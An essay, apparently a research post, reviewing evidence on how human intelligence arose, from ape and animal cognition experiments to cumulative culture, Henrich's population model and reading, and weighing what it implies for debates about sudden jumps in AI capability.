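Spaceships and power plants are the work of millions of people over many generations, so psychologists compare individuals to find out what the brain alone contributes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had no schooling.

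On physical tests, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On social tests, such as copying a solution or using another's gaze to find a reward, the children averaged about 74%, and the apes between 33% and 36%. Young children showed no general advantage over chimpanzees, but a large one in learning from others. The theory of social learning, the main rival to explanations based on raw intelligence, predicts this pattern.

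The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the signals of another species. The children already had some language. They were also many years from adulthood, when people can solve physical problems that no ape can, so equal scores at that age don't show that the two species have equal potential.

In one memory task, a chimpanzee even appeared to do better than people. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, flashed five numerals on a screen and then covered them with white squares, which the subject had to touch in the order of the numerals underneath. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, and university students about 40%. But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly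 presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, found that people who trained on the task could match his accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people, though the small difference between the species on this task is still surprising.

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that human intelligence evolved through a general increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time, rather than through one special talent, social or otherwise. They therefore expect other species to partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human, and humans to have an advantage in basic memory and learning as well as in language or mathematics.

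Cantlon and Piantadosi cite evidence that other primates can follow a gaze, cooperate, teach and predict what others will do, though in fewer situations and with less depth than humans. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box from others, but the children, aged three and four, were the only ones to copy solutions with three stages. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the amount of information made the difference. They also report that humans are better at remembering objects and sequences and faster at simple learning. If they are right, Herrmann and colleagues' social tests might have been harder for apes partly because they involved more information. This needs testing, for example with physical and social tasks that make equal demands on memory.

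Their third prediction, that a small increase in capacity can produce an entirely new ability, is the important one for AI. Suppose an animal hears two patterns equally often, A-B-A and C-B-C, and has to predict the third sound. If it can remember only the previous sound, which is always B, it will be right half the time however long it practises. If it can remember one more sound, it can learn the rule and be right every time.

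An ability could thus require a certain level of intelligence without depending on any special mechanism. Each new rule might require a different minimum capacity, so a steady rise in capacity would make a long series of new abilities possible, most of them minor. This fits the anatomy, since the human brain looks like an enlarged ape brain. It is harder to reconcile with stone tools that appeared without any increase in brain size, although Cantlon and Piantadosi tie capacity to the density of neurons, which can't be measured from skulls. Their theory doesn't predict runaway growth, because learning a more complicated rule doesn't by itself enlarge the learner's memory.

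### Self-reflection in other animals

In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees already have perception, concepts and memory for events and skills, "and then we add some reflection to that, and get a human". If so, self-reflection might be what sets off runaway growth in intelligence. One way to test this is to look for self-reflection in animals that have had no such growth.

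*The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin* (Smith et al., 1995) describes a dolphin trained to press one paddle for a high tone and another for anything lower. A third paddle let it skip the trial. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones close to the boundary between the two, where it made the most mistakes. It may have sensed its own uncertainty, but a simpler explanation is that it may just have learned that certain tones seldom led to a reward.

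In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) designed an experiment to rule out the possibility that monkeys were reacting to how difficult a test looked. Two monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to choose it from among four. Before the four pictures appeared, they could usually take the test, for a chance of a good reward, or decline it for a smaller but certain one. On some trials they had to take it. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on forced ones, and both declined much more often when Hampton had shown no picture at all. Since they decided before seeing the test, they couldn't have been reacting to its apparent difficulty. They seem to have been using information about whether they remembered.

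Mirror tests are meant to show whether an animal recognises its own body, which doesn't require any knowledge of its own thinking. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees that were used to mirrors. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks on their own faces. Monkeys in the same experiment did not, although Hampton's monkeys could judge their own memories. *The elephant brain in numbers* notes that elephants share this ability with great apes, and tentatively suggests that it depends on the number of cortical neurons. In 2019 Kohda and colleagues cast doubt on any such link by reporting that cleaner wrasse, small reef fish with tiny brains, tried to scrape off marks that they could see only in a mirror. Researchers dispute what the fish understood.

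The experiments on uncertainty, which are the better evidence here, count against the simplest version of the gate, in which any self-reflection is enough to start runaway growth in intelligence. Monkeys, whose ancestors separated from ours around 25 million years ago, have some self-reflection, and it hasn't led to such growth. An animal's sense that it has forgotten something may help it decide what to do next, but it doesn't give the animal a way to improve its memory.

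The animal experiments do not rule out a threshold at a higher level. No animal, including humans, has combined detailed self-knowledge with the power to act on it, but an AI with access to its own weights might. The experiments also can't show whether a loop of self-improvement requires richer self-reflection, because no animal has had such a loop without it.

### One lineage, seen by its own descendants

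The evolution of human intelligence on Earth is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Similar evolution might nearly always fail on other planets, but anyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did.

The timing of human evolution partly gets around this problem. Yudkowsky, following work by Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, imagines many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so almost everyone fails. Among those who succeed, the hundred-hour locks will have taken about as long as the ten-hour ones, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. Very improbable steps should likewise be spread fairly evenly over the history of a planet that completed them all. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* are about a thousandth of the history of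 life on Earth, which is too short for a typical step of this kind. Yudkowsky concludes that any extraordinary luck came earlier, perhaps at the origin of life or of many-celled organisms, and that the path from ape to human was about as difficult as it looks.

The human case shows that a brain with about twice the cortical neurons of an ape's, and an unknown number of other changes, can support science. It is much weaker evidence about what comes next. If humans are far ahead of chimpanzees because they crossed a threshold, such as being able to build on one another's knowledge, an AI that starts with human knowledge can't gain the same advantage again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only just over that threshold, and that there are probably more thresholds above it, since we can't copy or rewrite our minds. He admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute either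 view.

Studying a single lineage also can't separate causes that changed together. Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, so there are several cases of brain growth to compare, although these were close relatives with much in common. Only one of the lineages built cities and laboratories, long after its brain had reached full size and while its average brain size was, if anything, shrinking. A larger brain may have been necessary for farming, writing and science, but it can't explain why they all came in the last twelve thousand years or so.

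## Cumulative culture: evidence from archaeology, experiments and models

The main rival to explanations based on brain size is that humans pulled ahead of other apes by copying one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up. On this account, people learned an existing design, such as a sewn canoe, and occasionally someone improved it slightly and others copied the improvement before it was lost, so nobody had to be clever enough to invent the canoe from scratch. Psychologists call this accumulation the ratchet effect, because a ratchet turns one way and doesn't slip back.

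Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, sort the explanations into two groups. In "individual cognition" accounts, people became more intelligent, so they invented more and could master harder skills. In "cultural evolution" accounts, people became unusually good at learning from others, through abilities such as imitation and working out what someone else is trying to do. The threshold that humans crossed was in the individual mind if the first group is right, but in how much knowledge passes from one mind to the next if the second is right. In the second case, a population might cross the threshold without anyone in it becoming more intelligent.

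### The loop between culture and genes

Culture and genes can change each other. When people began to keep animals for milk, adults who could digest it had more surviving children, and the genes responsible spread in several separate populations. More people could then live on milk, which encouraged more dairy farming. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) looks for similar feedback loops among much earlier hominins.

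In the best-known proposed feedback loop, stone tools give access to meat and other rich food. Such food needs less chewing and can be digested by a shorter gut, which leaves more energy for a larger brain. The larger brain then allows more complex hunting and toolmaking. *Homo erectus* fits this pattern. It had smaller teeth, a smaller gut and a larger brain than earlier hominins, and the first hand-axes appeared at around the same time, about 1.8 million years ago.

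Fossils seldom show which change came first. A bony projection that steadies the middle of the hand appears in a specimen from 1.42 million years ago. The projection may have evolved because hominins used heavy hand-axes, or heavy hand-axes may have become practical only once hominins had it. Key calls several of his proposed loops conjecture.

In these loops the product does improve the producer, but only through genetic change. By the figures Yudkowsky used, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 22,000 years to spread, so a loop that depends on such mutations is bound to be slow. It may also be short. In a dairying population, for example, selection has nothing left to favor once nearly everyone can digest milk. Stout and Hecht see no reason to assume that feedback between culture and brains would sustain itself indefinitely once started. They point out that the fossil record shows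 several lineages changing at different times, with pauses.

Another puzzle is why only one lineage got very far with cumulative culture. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, distinguished two ways for a habit to spread. A young hominin that follows its elders to a good supply of stone may discover for itself how to strike off flakes. The habit then survives in the group, but every learner starts from nothing, so a gifted toolmaker's improvement is lost when the toolmaker dies. If the young can learn new movements by watching, they can start from the improved version.

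Boyd and Richerson's models suggest why the second ability has trouble evolving when it is rare. Suppose an animal has a 5% chance of working out a useful skill alone, and the environment changes about once in a hundred generations, making the old skill useless. The first animal born with the ability to copy observes one member of the previous generation, which has the skill only 5% of the time. In a population where every animal can copy, the skill builds up between changes, and the animal it observes has the skill 84% of the time. Copying is therefore about 17 times as valuable when it is common as when it is rare. If the burden of the extra brain tissue that copying requires falls between those two benefits, copying will persist in a population where it is already common but will never spread in one where it is rare.

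Boyd and Richerson call this an "adaptive valley". They suspect that the ability to copy first evolved for some other purpose, such as predicting what others in the group would do by understanding their beliefs and goals. Stout and Hecht object that this raises the same puzzle again, because predicting others' behaviour ought to be useful to many social animals.

AI developers had no such valley to cross. A vast stock of text worth learning from existed before anyone built a language model.

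### Stone tools over 3.3 million years

If knowledge was building up, tools should eventually have become too complicated for one person to invent. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when that happened by counting the steps needed to make each kind of stone tool. They compared the counts with what is possible without accumulated knowledge. For that baseline they used the tools of other primates, the efforts of people with no experience of working stone, and flakes struck at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

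| Period | Steps to make a tool | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | overlapping it, or slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | well above it |

The maximum rose by one step in the first 2.7 million years and by eleven in the last 600,000. Hominins don't seem to have repeatedly lost the craft early on. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated African sites from the Oldowan, the early period of simple flakes, and found none long enough to suggest that toolmaking had died out. Either hominins passed on the skill for around a million years without adding much to it, or it was simple enough for them to keep reinventing it.

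Counting the steps it takes to make a stone tool leaves out a lot. Wood and hide usually rot, but Key reports wooden structures, digging sticks and spears from at least 400,000 years ago, some of which may have had much older forerunners. A tool that takes few steps can also be hard to make. Stout and Hecht describe volunteers who trained in stone-working for an average of 167 hours over 22 months. The volunteers came to understand the craft much better, but their control of the hammer hardly improved. Early toolmakers may therefore have needed more help from one another than the step counts suggest. Paige and Perreault say that hominins relied on cumulative culture "by at least" 600,000 years ago, which allows for an earlier start.

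Other evidence from the same period supports their date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that toolmakers began to fix stone heads to wooden handles with adhesive, which is extremely hard to learn just by watching. The second phase of brain growth began about 700,000 years ago, according to Gingerich's measurements, so brain growth and cumulative culture may have reinforced each other at that point. But the first phase, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago, brought almost no increase in the number of steps, so larger brains alone did not start cumulative culture.

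### The revolution that may not have happened

According to *Expanding the causal menu*, archaeologists long thought that "behavioural modernity" appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago, a view they no longer generally hold. The term covers behaviour that is unique to *Homo sapiens* or much more developed in our species than in Neanderthals, such as making art and ornaments and trading over long distances. Because people had already looked much like us for a long time, the archaeologist Richard Klein suggested that a late genetic change had reorganised the brain. If he was right, behavioural modernity would be a good example of an ability that becomes possible only with enough intelligence.

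In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged this view in *The Revolution That Wasn't*. They argued that it rested on the accident that archaeologists had dug far more in Europe than in Africa. In the African record, they found the same behaviours appearing one at a time, at widely separated sites:

- Blades, grindstones and ground pigment about 280,000 years ago.
- Shellfish gathering and long-distance exchange about 140,000 years ago.
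- Fishing, bone tools and barbed points between about 110,000 and 90,000 years ago.

On their account, Europe seemed to have a revolution because people arrived there with skills their ancestors had built up in Africa over more than 200,000 years. Later finds have pushed some of the dates back further. Key dates the first barbed bone points to 800,000 years ago.

A gradual record is hard to reconcile with a single late mutation. Some techniques also appeared and then disappeared, which explanations based on the brain don't predict. The finely worked stone points of southern Africa's Still Bay industry, for instance, date from between about 77,000 and 70,000 years ago. The people who stopped making them presumably had the same kind of brain as those who started. If skills can disappear while brains stay the same, something other than the brain must help to sustain them.

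### Copying in people, chimpanzees and bumblebees

To watch knowledge build up, experimenters have people learn from one another in a chain, with each newcomer replacing someone who leaves. How accurately people need to copy depends on the task. Stout and Hecht report that chains of people making paper aeroplanes or spaghetti towers improved their designs even when newcomers saw only the finished object. For harder tasks, such as building a device to hold a weight, newcomers may need to see how their predecessors did it. In stone-working, knowledge of good technique faded quickly along the chain if newcomers had little time to practise, even when their predecessors could explain it in words.

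Until recently there was little sign of cumulative culture in other species. *Complexity and technological evolution* cites a review that found the evidence inconclusive for chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, macaques and crows. Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others something they don't invent for themselves.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia boxes that released peanuts. To work a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups and put the boxes back. Over the next three months, 14 others learned to work the boxes.

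Alice Bridges and colleagues did much the same with bumblebees. To reach sugar water in their box, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which brought no reward, and then push a red one. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers trained a few bees to open it by rewarding the first step, then withdrawing that reward. When untrained bees foraged alongside these demonstrators, 5 out of 15 learned both steps without ever receiving a reward for the first.

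If cumulative culture means learning what one could not have invented alone, a bumblebee, with fewer than a million neurons, seems to have part of the ability it requires. Learning such knowledge from others therefore does not require anything close to human intelligence. But people supplied the knowledge in both experiments, and no animal improved it. Failure to find the solution over a few weeks or months also does not prove that no bee or chimpanzee ever could.

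An earlier experiment did show improvement from one generation to the next. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro released homing pigeons in pairs, regularly replacing the more experienced bird with a new one. Successive pairs flew more direct routes, which ended up more efficient than those of birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. But a route home can't be shorter than a straight line, so this kind of improvement soon reaches a limit. Human technology is unusual in how often one improvement makes others possible.

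Wild chimpanzees may have some cumulative culture too. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared genetic traces of migration between chimpanzee populations with those populations' foraging techniques. The most complex techniques, which involve sets of tools, were closely associated with past migration. But chimpanzees rarely move between groups, and usually only females do, so new combinations of techniques have few chances to arise. This suggests that the number of minds in contact may matter as much as how able each one is.

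### A threshold in the number of learners

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned that idea into a simple equation. Imagine a group in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, say the best maker of fishing nets. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but by luck or experiment a few turn out better, and the next generation copies the best of those. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

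Δz = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

- z is the average level of skill, and Δz is the change in it.
- a is the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original. It is larger for skills that are hard to learn.
- b is how widely the attempts vary.
- N is the number of people learning from one another.

The second term is how much the best of N attempts is expected to beat a typical one. The constant 0.577 comes from the bell-like curve Henrich chose for the attempts. Skill grows if the best attempt more than makes up for the usual loss in copying, which happens when N is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577).

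Take a hard skill for which a is eight times b. Only about one learner in 3,000 then does better than the person they copy. The threshold is e^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. Above it, skill builds up generation after generation. Below it, the same people with the same brains gradually lose what their ancestors knew. For an easier skill, with a only five times b, 83 learners are enough. The table gives the change in skill per generation, in units of b:

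| Number of learners | Easier skill (a/b = 5) | Harder skill (a/b = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| 800 | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +0.9 |

A group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800 would therefore keep improving its easier skills while losing its harder ones. The losses would stop once the remaining skills were simple enough for the smaller group to sustain.

In the equation, greater intelligence could reduce a, since better learners lose less in copying. Each time the ratio a/b falls by one, the threshold number of learners falls by a factor of about 2.7. A small gain in individual ability or a merger with a neighbouring population could therefore shift a population from losing skills to accumulating them. It would be hard to tell these two causes apart from the archaeological record alone.

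Above the threshold, a constant number of learners raises skill by the same amount in every generation, so crossing it doesn't produce runaway growth. Growth speeds up only if greater skill leads to more learners, for instance by feeding more people. Even then it speeds up slowly, because doubling N adds only 0.69b to the gain per generation. How fast this is in practice depends on what z measures. If each extra unit of skill doubles a hunter's catch, a steady rise in z means exponential growth in food.

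Laboratory groups behave roughly as the model predicts. In 2013 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues asked people to reproduce a complicated picture with unfamiliar software and to leave advice for the next participants. Some newcomers could learn from five predecessors and others from only one. After ten rounds, the worst performer with five predecessors did better than the best performer with one. In the same year, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The larger groups lost less knowledge and made improvements more often. These experiments show that the mechanism can work in small groups of students, but they don't measure a or b for real crafts, and Henrich had no measurements either.

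The same reasoning could explain the African record. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended Henrich's model to groups connected by migration. They estimated that population density in sub-Saharan Africa when modern behaviour first appeared there was similar to Europe's about 45,000 years ago, when such behaviour became common in Europe. On this account, techniques would come and go with the number of people in contact, without any change in the brain. Population estimates that far back are rough, though.

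### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People had walked there from Australia by about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left their descendants on an island 200 km from the mainland. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about two dozen kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn-bark canoes.

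Some of the difference came from loss. The oldest known Tasmanian bone tools date from at least 18,000 years ago. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had vanished. Fish had once been a major source of meat, but fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools, which are easier to learn to make, meanwhile became smaller and finer. Henrich estimated that the island had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. He counted only adults of one sex who were young enough to take up new techniques, which left about 800 learners for any one craft.

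Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up these things for good reasons. Seals and seabirds may have been a better source of food than fish, and grease rubbed into the skin may have kept people warmer than clothes. Henrich replied by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which has a similar but colder climate. Its people also hunted seals and greased their skin, yet they had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many of them, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to explain the whole pattern by climate, but Tasmanians may still have given up some things by choice, for example if they had a taboo on fish. One critic suggests that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

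Krist Vaesen and colleagues made a broader attack in 2016. They objected that Henrich had assumed everyone could find and copy the most skilled person, and that population size has no effect if people learn only from their parents. They also cited studies in which hunter-gatherer groups with more members did not have more complex tools. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the threshold stays the same as long as people sometimes learn from the most skilled. If they do so a tenth of the time, skill rises or falls a tenth as fast. They added that the relevant number is how many people share knowledge, which a census of one group doesn't measure.

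The first answer follows from the equation. The second is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any small group with complex tools might have had well-connected neighbours. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* reports mixed findings, with some suggestion that the link is stronger in societies that produce their own food than among hunter-gatherers. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on the Tasmanian case. The model is best taken as proof that there can be a threshold in population size, with some support from experiments and uncertain support from prehistory.

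### Did people learn to reflect from one another?

Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, argue that culture includes some ways of thinking as well as tools and techniques. They propose that imitation, understanding other minds and metacognition are "cognitive gadgets", which people learn from others much as they learn to make nets. In their account, genes supplied bigger brains, longer childhoods and better working memory, but culture built these specialised abilities.

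They describe two kinds of selection. In the slow kind, people learn from their parents, and useful habits spread because families that have them raise more children. Wild dolphins in Australia may be a present-day example, since some mothers show their daughters how to forage with a sponge over the beak, and those mothers seem to have more offspring. In the fast kind, people choose whom to copy, and a technique can spread within a single lifetime because its best practitioners attract the most learners.

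Birch and Heyes think that fast cumulative culture could not begin until people had explicit rules about whom to copy, such as "learn from whoever makes the most symmetrical hand-axes". Following such a rule means thinking about one's own learning, a simple form of self-reflection. They guess that parents began to hand down such rules about 700,000 years ago. There is no evidence that children under four or five use them, or that any other animal does. Better rules helped people copy more accurately, and groups of good imitators attracted newcomers, which gave the next generation more people to learn from.

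If this is right, culture improved some of the mental abilities that produce it. This would be an exception to Yudkowsky's view that the human mind stayed almost unchanged while its products improved. However, the evidence is indirect. Birch and Heyes discuss imitation, which babies may learn partly from adults who imitate them, in much more detail than metacognition. They present the whole account as a hypothesis that deserves testing.

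It would also change what we should expect of self-reflection as a gate. Monkeys can sense whether they remember something, but they can't tell another monkey, so they can't build up methods for using that sense. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, published the same year, Heyes and colleagues argue that people learn to judge their own thinking largely by discussing it with others. If so, a person alone on an island from birth might have a full-sized human brain but poor self-reflection. A language model, by contrast, trains on a huge amount of writing in which people check their reasoning and admit doubts, so it could pick up those habits long before it matched people in other ways. But the habits are for examining a human mind and might not suit a model, which could repeat them without getting accurate information about its own workings.

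### Was the human jump a one-time gain?

Pope argues against the prediction that AI will undergo a "sharp left turn", a sudden and general leap in ability like the one that separated humans from other apes. He concludes that culture fully explains the human leap and that AI will not make a similar one. The essay's opening part, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, gives an illustrative calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture saves even a ten-thousandth of what would otherwise be lost at death, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as it could through genes.

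The figure shows how much learning there was for culture to preserve, but its exact value means little, because an adjustment to a brain and a generation of natural selection are not comparable units. Pope argues that AI developers have never wasted learning on that scale. They use most of their compute to train one large model, not millions of small ones that they then delete. They do usually start each new model from scratch, but each is much larger than the last. If every model uses ten times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering everything they learned would save little. AI has also had access to human culture from the start, through text.

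Pope names two feedback loops that could cause an intelligence explosion: AI systems that do AI research, and AI systems that seek out new data to learn from. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and thinks people should judge them by experiments on AI rather than by analogy with apes.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to dismissing the human leap as evidence just because its cause can be explained. He argues in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that almost no historical comparison could count as evidence by this standard, since the mechanism is never quite the same. A commenter on that response defends Pope, saying that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, in which case one is not evidence about the other. That defense is sound if we know what caused the human leap, but the evidence from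 tools, fossils and experiments doesn't settle the cause.

Pope's description of other animals is too stark. Chimpanzees and even bumblebees can pass on skills they did not invent, so some learning outlived individual animals before humans evolved. Something must have made this social learning far more productive in humans. It might have been a gradual increase in the accuracy of copying, a growing population, or an invention such as language, which makes many new things possible at once. A sudden leap in AI is easier to imagine if the cause was an invention, because AI developers might have overlooked a comparable one.

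Farming and industry also fit poorly with the idea of a single gain, because both brought large jumps in what people could do long after culture had begun to accumulate. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* reports that various prehistoric populations grew faster as they became larger, as populations did during the Industrial Revolution. Pope could reply that these were late results of the same original gain. In that case, AI developers did not use up the gain by giving their models human text, because a population that pools its discoveries can keep accelerating.

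AI systems might also pool discoveries much better than people do. A computer can copy a trained model exactly, so in Henrich's equation the loss in copying, a, falls to zero for whatever the model has already learned. The threshold then drops below one learner and nothing is forgotten, which has never been true of people. Pope's argument that AI has already had the benefit of culture applies much less to AI systems learning from each other than to AI systems learning from humans.

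However, perfect copying is not enough for fast progress. Even when a is zero, going from a thousand learners to a million less than doubles the gain in each round, because the gain depends on the logarithm of N. Progress also needs variety. If a million copies of one model all try the same thing, b is zero and so is the gain. This is a mathematical version of Salvaggio's worry about identical agents. In 2016 Derex and Boyd found that human groups whose members could always see everyone's work reached less complex solutions than partly connected groups, because the fully connected groups settled too early on the same approach.

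The equation also assumes that learners can tell whose attempt is best. A net-maker can count fish, and an AI can check whether its code passes a test, but it is much harder to tell which of a thousand research ideas will produce useful results. It is also hard to merge what two AI models have separately learned into a third, even though copying one model is easy.

Current AI systems have a limitation that also resembles the one Pope sees in early humans. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what one copy works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it as notes or uses it in later training. If developers enabled millions of copies to learn continuously and share the results, there might be a second large gain of the kind that culture gave humans. Its size would depend on how much the copies discover that is new and how much of the gain current training already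 captures.

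## Writing, science and economic growth: people improving their own thinking

Nobody in the Stone Age planned the growth of culture, but in the last few thousand years people have made tools and institutions for thinking, including writing, numerals, schools, experimental science and computers. Making them is the closest any species has come to working on its own intelligence. Some of the inventors hoped that better thinkers would go on to make better tools.

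### Reading and numerals

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for human brains to have evolved for it, so readers use circuits that evolved for something else. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. In readers, an area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded more strongly to text and slightly less to faces. Readers' brains also responded more strongly to speech. Most of the changes appeared even in people who had learned as adults, as Bownds (2010) notes in *How reading rewires the brain*.

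Readers and non-readers differ in other ways, such as wealth, so experiments in which people learn to read are better evidence. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, taught adults to read and found changes in their visual systems. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes a trial that randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or in spoken language. The two kinds of lesson changed the children's visual responses differently, but learning to read caused no clear loss in the response to faces or objects.

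Reading therefore reorganises part of the brain, but there is little sign that education adds neurons. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* reports that, in one region important for memory, the number of neurons did not differ between men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight.

Writing's effect on reasoning is harder to separate from the effect of schooling, because most people learn to read at school. In the 1970s the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and usually learn it at home. Knowing the script helped people with tasks similar to those they used it for, such as giving clear instructions, but did not improve their reasoning in general. Schooling made people better at explaining their answers.

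Numbers also help people with specific tasks. Number words let them keep an exact quantity in mind, and written numerals let them work with quantities too large to remember. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues tested speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers. The speakers could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes once the researchers hid it.

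Both inventions made later ones easier. Written numerals made it possible to print tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Charles Babbage wanted tables without errors, so he designed calculating machines in the 1820s. But people couldn't repeat this process, so it was a cascade in Yudkowsky's sense rather than a cycle. Each child also has to spend years learning to read, because a literate parent can't copy the skill into the child's brain.

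### Schooling and the rise in IQ scores

Schooling improves performance on intelligence tests. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. IQ scores are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

Average IQ scores also rose for most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. He found that Americans gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from 31 countries and estimated an average gain of about 2.8 points a decade. Scores rose by about 4.1 points a decade on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material and about 2.1 on tests of acquired knowledge.

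Flynn doubted that these were gains in general intelligence. At three points a decade, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability, and Flynn thought it absurd to conclude that the average person had been so impaired. He also pointed to the Netherlands, where young men's scores rose by about 20 points in 30 years without a matching rise in discoveries. He came to think that schools and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and reason about hypothetical cases, skills that raise test scores. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that the gains in five sets of test results could not be explained only by a rise in the underlying abilities the tests were meant to measure.

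The rise has since reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied Norwegian military conscripts and found that scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. They found the same pattern when they compared brothers, so neither genetic change nor a different mix of families can explain most of it.

Better-educated societies can afford more schools and train better teachers, but this feedback loop is weak. The years of childhood available for schooling are limited, and the Norwegian results show that gains can disappear while a country stays rich.

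### Science, and a plan to improve the improvers

Experimental science changed how people decide what to believe. Researchers publish their methods so that others can repeat the work and build on it. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) cites counts in which the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, then held steady at a doubling about every 15 years. By the same counts, the number of important discoveries doubled only every 20 years. In 60 years, journals would multiply by 16 but discoveries by eight, so each discovery took twice as much published work. Judging which discoveries are important is subjective, but on these figures science grew exponentially without running away.

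Computers offered a more direct way to improve research. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using them to raise human intelligence, starting with the people who designed the computers. His team would build tools that helped it build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing to an audience of about a thousand. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

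In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from this. Hanson had imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its improvements to itself and uses them to make more, until it can dominate the world economy. He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else. Engelbart had the right ideas early, in a field where tools improve other tools unusually often, but his team did not become radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson asked why we should expect a small group of AIs to achieve a takeoff when Engelbart's team had not.

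Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not help with most of the thinking. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but the writer still has to think of them. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing work that went into dealing with the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for chips, electricity and most new ideas. If it produced 1% of the progress it used, making its own work 50% more productive would speed up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

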